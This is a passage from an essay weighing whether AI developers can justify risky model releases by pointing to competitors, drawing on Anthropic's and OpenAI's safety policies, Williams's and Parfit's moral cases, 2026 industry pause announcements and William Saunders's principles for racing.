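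Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

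Anthropic may therefore justify going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis", that is, by arguing that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic has used this wording since version 3.0.

Under the policy, if Anthropic relies on such an analysis when the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. That promise is valuable because it lets readers judge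 a release against both baselines.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it still commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable, though he appreciates its honesty about the change.

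The most questionable word in Anthropic's definition is "unavoidably". One company may be unable to avoid the risk from its rivals, but the companies together could avoid it, and so could a government with power over all of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

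The clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, so OpenAI can't relax its rules based on a prediction. But several companies might relax their safeguards in response to the same careless rival. Each could honestly judge its own change too small to matter, even though together the changes added a lot of risk. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

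### George the chemist

Williams discussed a similar excuse in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George is an unemployed chemist with a doctorate, poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the work with greater zeal.

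Williams doubts that George should take the job, though he obviously should if only the results matter. Williams thinks each person has a special responsibility for what he does, which differs from his responsibility for what other people do if he fails to stop them. Under a theory that ignores this difference, George would have to give up his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans made that useful.

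Williams was concerned with George's integrity, not with the people the weapons might kill. Suppose George takes the job, and a gas he helped design kills a villager. He can tell her family that the other chemist would have produced a deadlier gas sooner. That may be true, and a good reason for what he did, but he still helped make the gas that killed her. Similarly, someone who steals a bicycle minutes before another thief would have taken it leaves the owner no worse off, but he has still stolen it.

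A consequentialist can reasonably reply that if George really would slow the research down, the villagers should want him in the laboratory, and that by refusing he would keep his conscience clear but villagers would die as a result. The reply is even stronger for the example deployment. If the release truly cuts the farmer's risk from three in a million to one in a million, anyone who cared only about the farmer would choose it. He is one of the people the release makes safer, so the developer isn't sacrificing him for somebody else's benefit. An ex ante contractualist would say that he has no complaint about the risk.

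That seems right about the size of the risk, provided that the rival would stay out of the market. It doesn't answer his objection that a company gambled with his life without asking him. It also requires the developer to behave as George would. George makes the world safer only if he works more slowly than the zealous chemist would. A developer that releases models as fast as its rivals, with similar safeguards, protects nobody, even if its leaders worry more.

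### Five firms with the same excuse

Suppose five firms each release a model with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and each claims that the other four would have released theirs anyway.

If each model could cause a catastrophe independently, the excuse fails. Four releases carry about 32,000 expected deaths, and the fifth raises the total to about 40,000. Each firm adds about 8,000 whatever the others do, so the farmer can complain to each of them about the risk it added.

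The excuse is harder to answer if the only danger is that terrorists will use one of the five models, and any of them would serve equally well. The risk is then one in a million whether one firm releases a model or all five do, so each firm can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. But if that were enough to answer the farmer's complaint, he would have no complaint against anyone, even though the five firms together had exposed him to a danger he wouldn't otherwise face.

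The British philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway, but hardly anyone would conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

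The farmer could complain against the five firms as a group, since together they could have spared him the risk. But competitors have no common leadership to answer him, and competition law may discourage them from agreeing to hold back. Dividing the blame equally among the firms would have the odd result that a firm could reduce its share by encouraging more competitors to enter the market.

It makes more sense for the farmer to hold each firm responsible for taking part, and to ask what it did to get the others to stop. A firm that offered to stop if its rivals did, and supported a law to bind them all, has a better answer than one that fought the law and then used its rivals as an excuse. He may also complain about any government that could have restrained all five firms and chose not to.

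### Whether anyone can change the baseline

The competitor argument treats other firms' plans as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the similar assumption that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If so, the risk from rivals also depends on choices, and in the autumn of 2026 two of the largest developers tried to influence those choices.

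In his first essay on the subject, "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Employees of frontier AI companies also appealed for a managed pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Later in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

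On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next generation. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and let officials block unsafe training and releases.

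Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal for common capability limits a few hours later. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. According to InfoCom, the company had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

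These delays are evidence that a developer can hold back without ruining itself. Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay to investors on 26 October and still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators also suggests that one company's restraint can lead others to show restraint.

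They are much weaker evidence that the whole industry will slow down. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. In June, the same blogger had dismissed the company's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because one of its rivals would never slow down.

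Promises that depend on rivals require some way to check what the rivals are doing. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores. But InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the scores, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits they are hard to compare between laboratories.

Other developers have not slowed down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the accord he signed with six technology companies has no legal force. Amodei thinks a complete halt would be hard to achieve and undesirable.

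If the developer delayed its model by six months, most of the competitors who mattered would be American, and Congress could bind them. Competition from China is the most common reason for thinking that even an American law would fail. But Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Suppose the six-month delay would halve the model's risk. The developer's American rivals would probably overtake it if it waited alone, but a Chinese company might only just catch up if they all waited.

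The estimate is rough. Chinese companies might speed up if they saw a chance to lead, or slow down if they had been learning from American releases. Either way, the argument depends on the risk from American rivals being unavoidable, but Congress could reduce that risk and so far has not.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposed principles in 2024 for people who build dangerous technology in a race. He defines a person as racing when she does something that would otherwise be bad, and her reason is that it is better for the world if she wins than if somebody else does. A developer that relies on the competitor argument is racing in this sense.

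His first principle is that risky decisions should have the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At the very least, they should involve people who don't stand to gain money or power from them. When the whole world faces the risk, he would ideally include people outside the United States and try to find out what the public thinks. He accepts that secrecy or lack of time can limit this, but he wants a specific reason rather than a general fear that enemies might learn something. Anthropic's trustees meet part of this standard because they have no financial stake in the company, but they don't represent the farmer.

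Saunders also opposes imposing significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits 10% greater than the harms would not be enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong by more than that. He thinks a tenfold margin might be enough for someone confident that their calculation is not wrong by a factor of ten. He wants developers to examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and independent reviewers to check both.

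Even the most favourable version of the competitor argument above falls short of this tenfold margin, because the developer's release prevents only three times as many expected deaths as it causes (24,000 from the rival's model against 8,000 from its own). If the release had only a 30% chance of keeping out a rival that would otherwise certainly go ahead, it would prevent 7,200 expected deaths, fewer than it causes. A tenfold margin may be too strict when waiting is also dangerous, but some margin seems necessary because nobody can measure what a rival would have done.

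Saunders also warns developers against racing their own shadow, by which he means hurrying because a rival seems close without checking that it is. A competitor that has kept up by copying the leader may not be able to overtake it. He thinks developers should also ask how much worse it would be if the rival won, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, even if they expect those alternatives to fail.

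At OpenAI, Saunders saw how easily people can make exceptions for themselves. An early draft of the Preparedness Framework didn't say whether the company would release a system it had rated a "Critical" risk. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted one. He remained uncomfortable that the chief executive was still the main person deciding whether a system was safe enough.

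Saunders would also have developers write down in advance when they would leave the race, and plan how to do it. Anthropic has done part of this by committing to wait if it has a clear lead, though that condition will rarely apply while companies are only months apart. Saunders's model is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Rotblat resigned in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.
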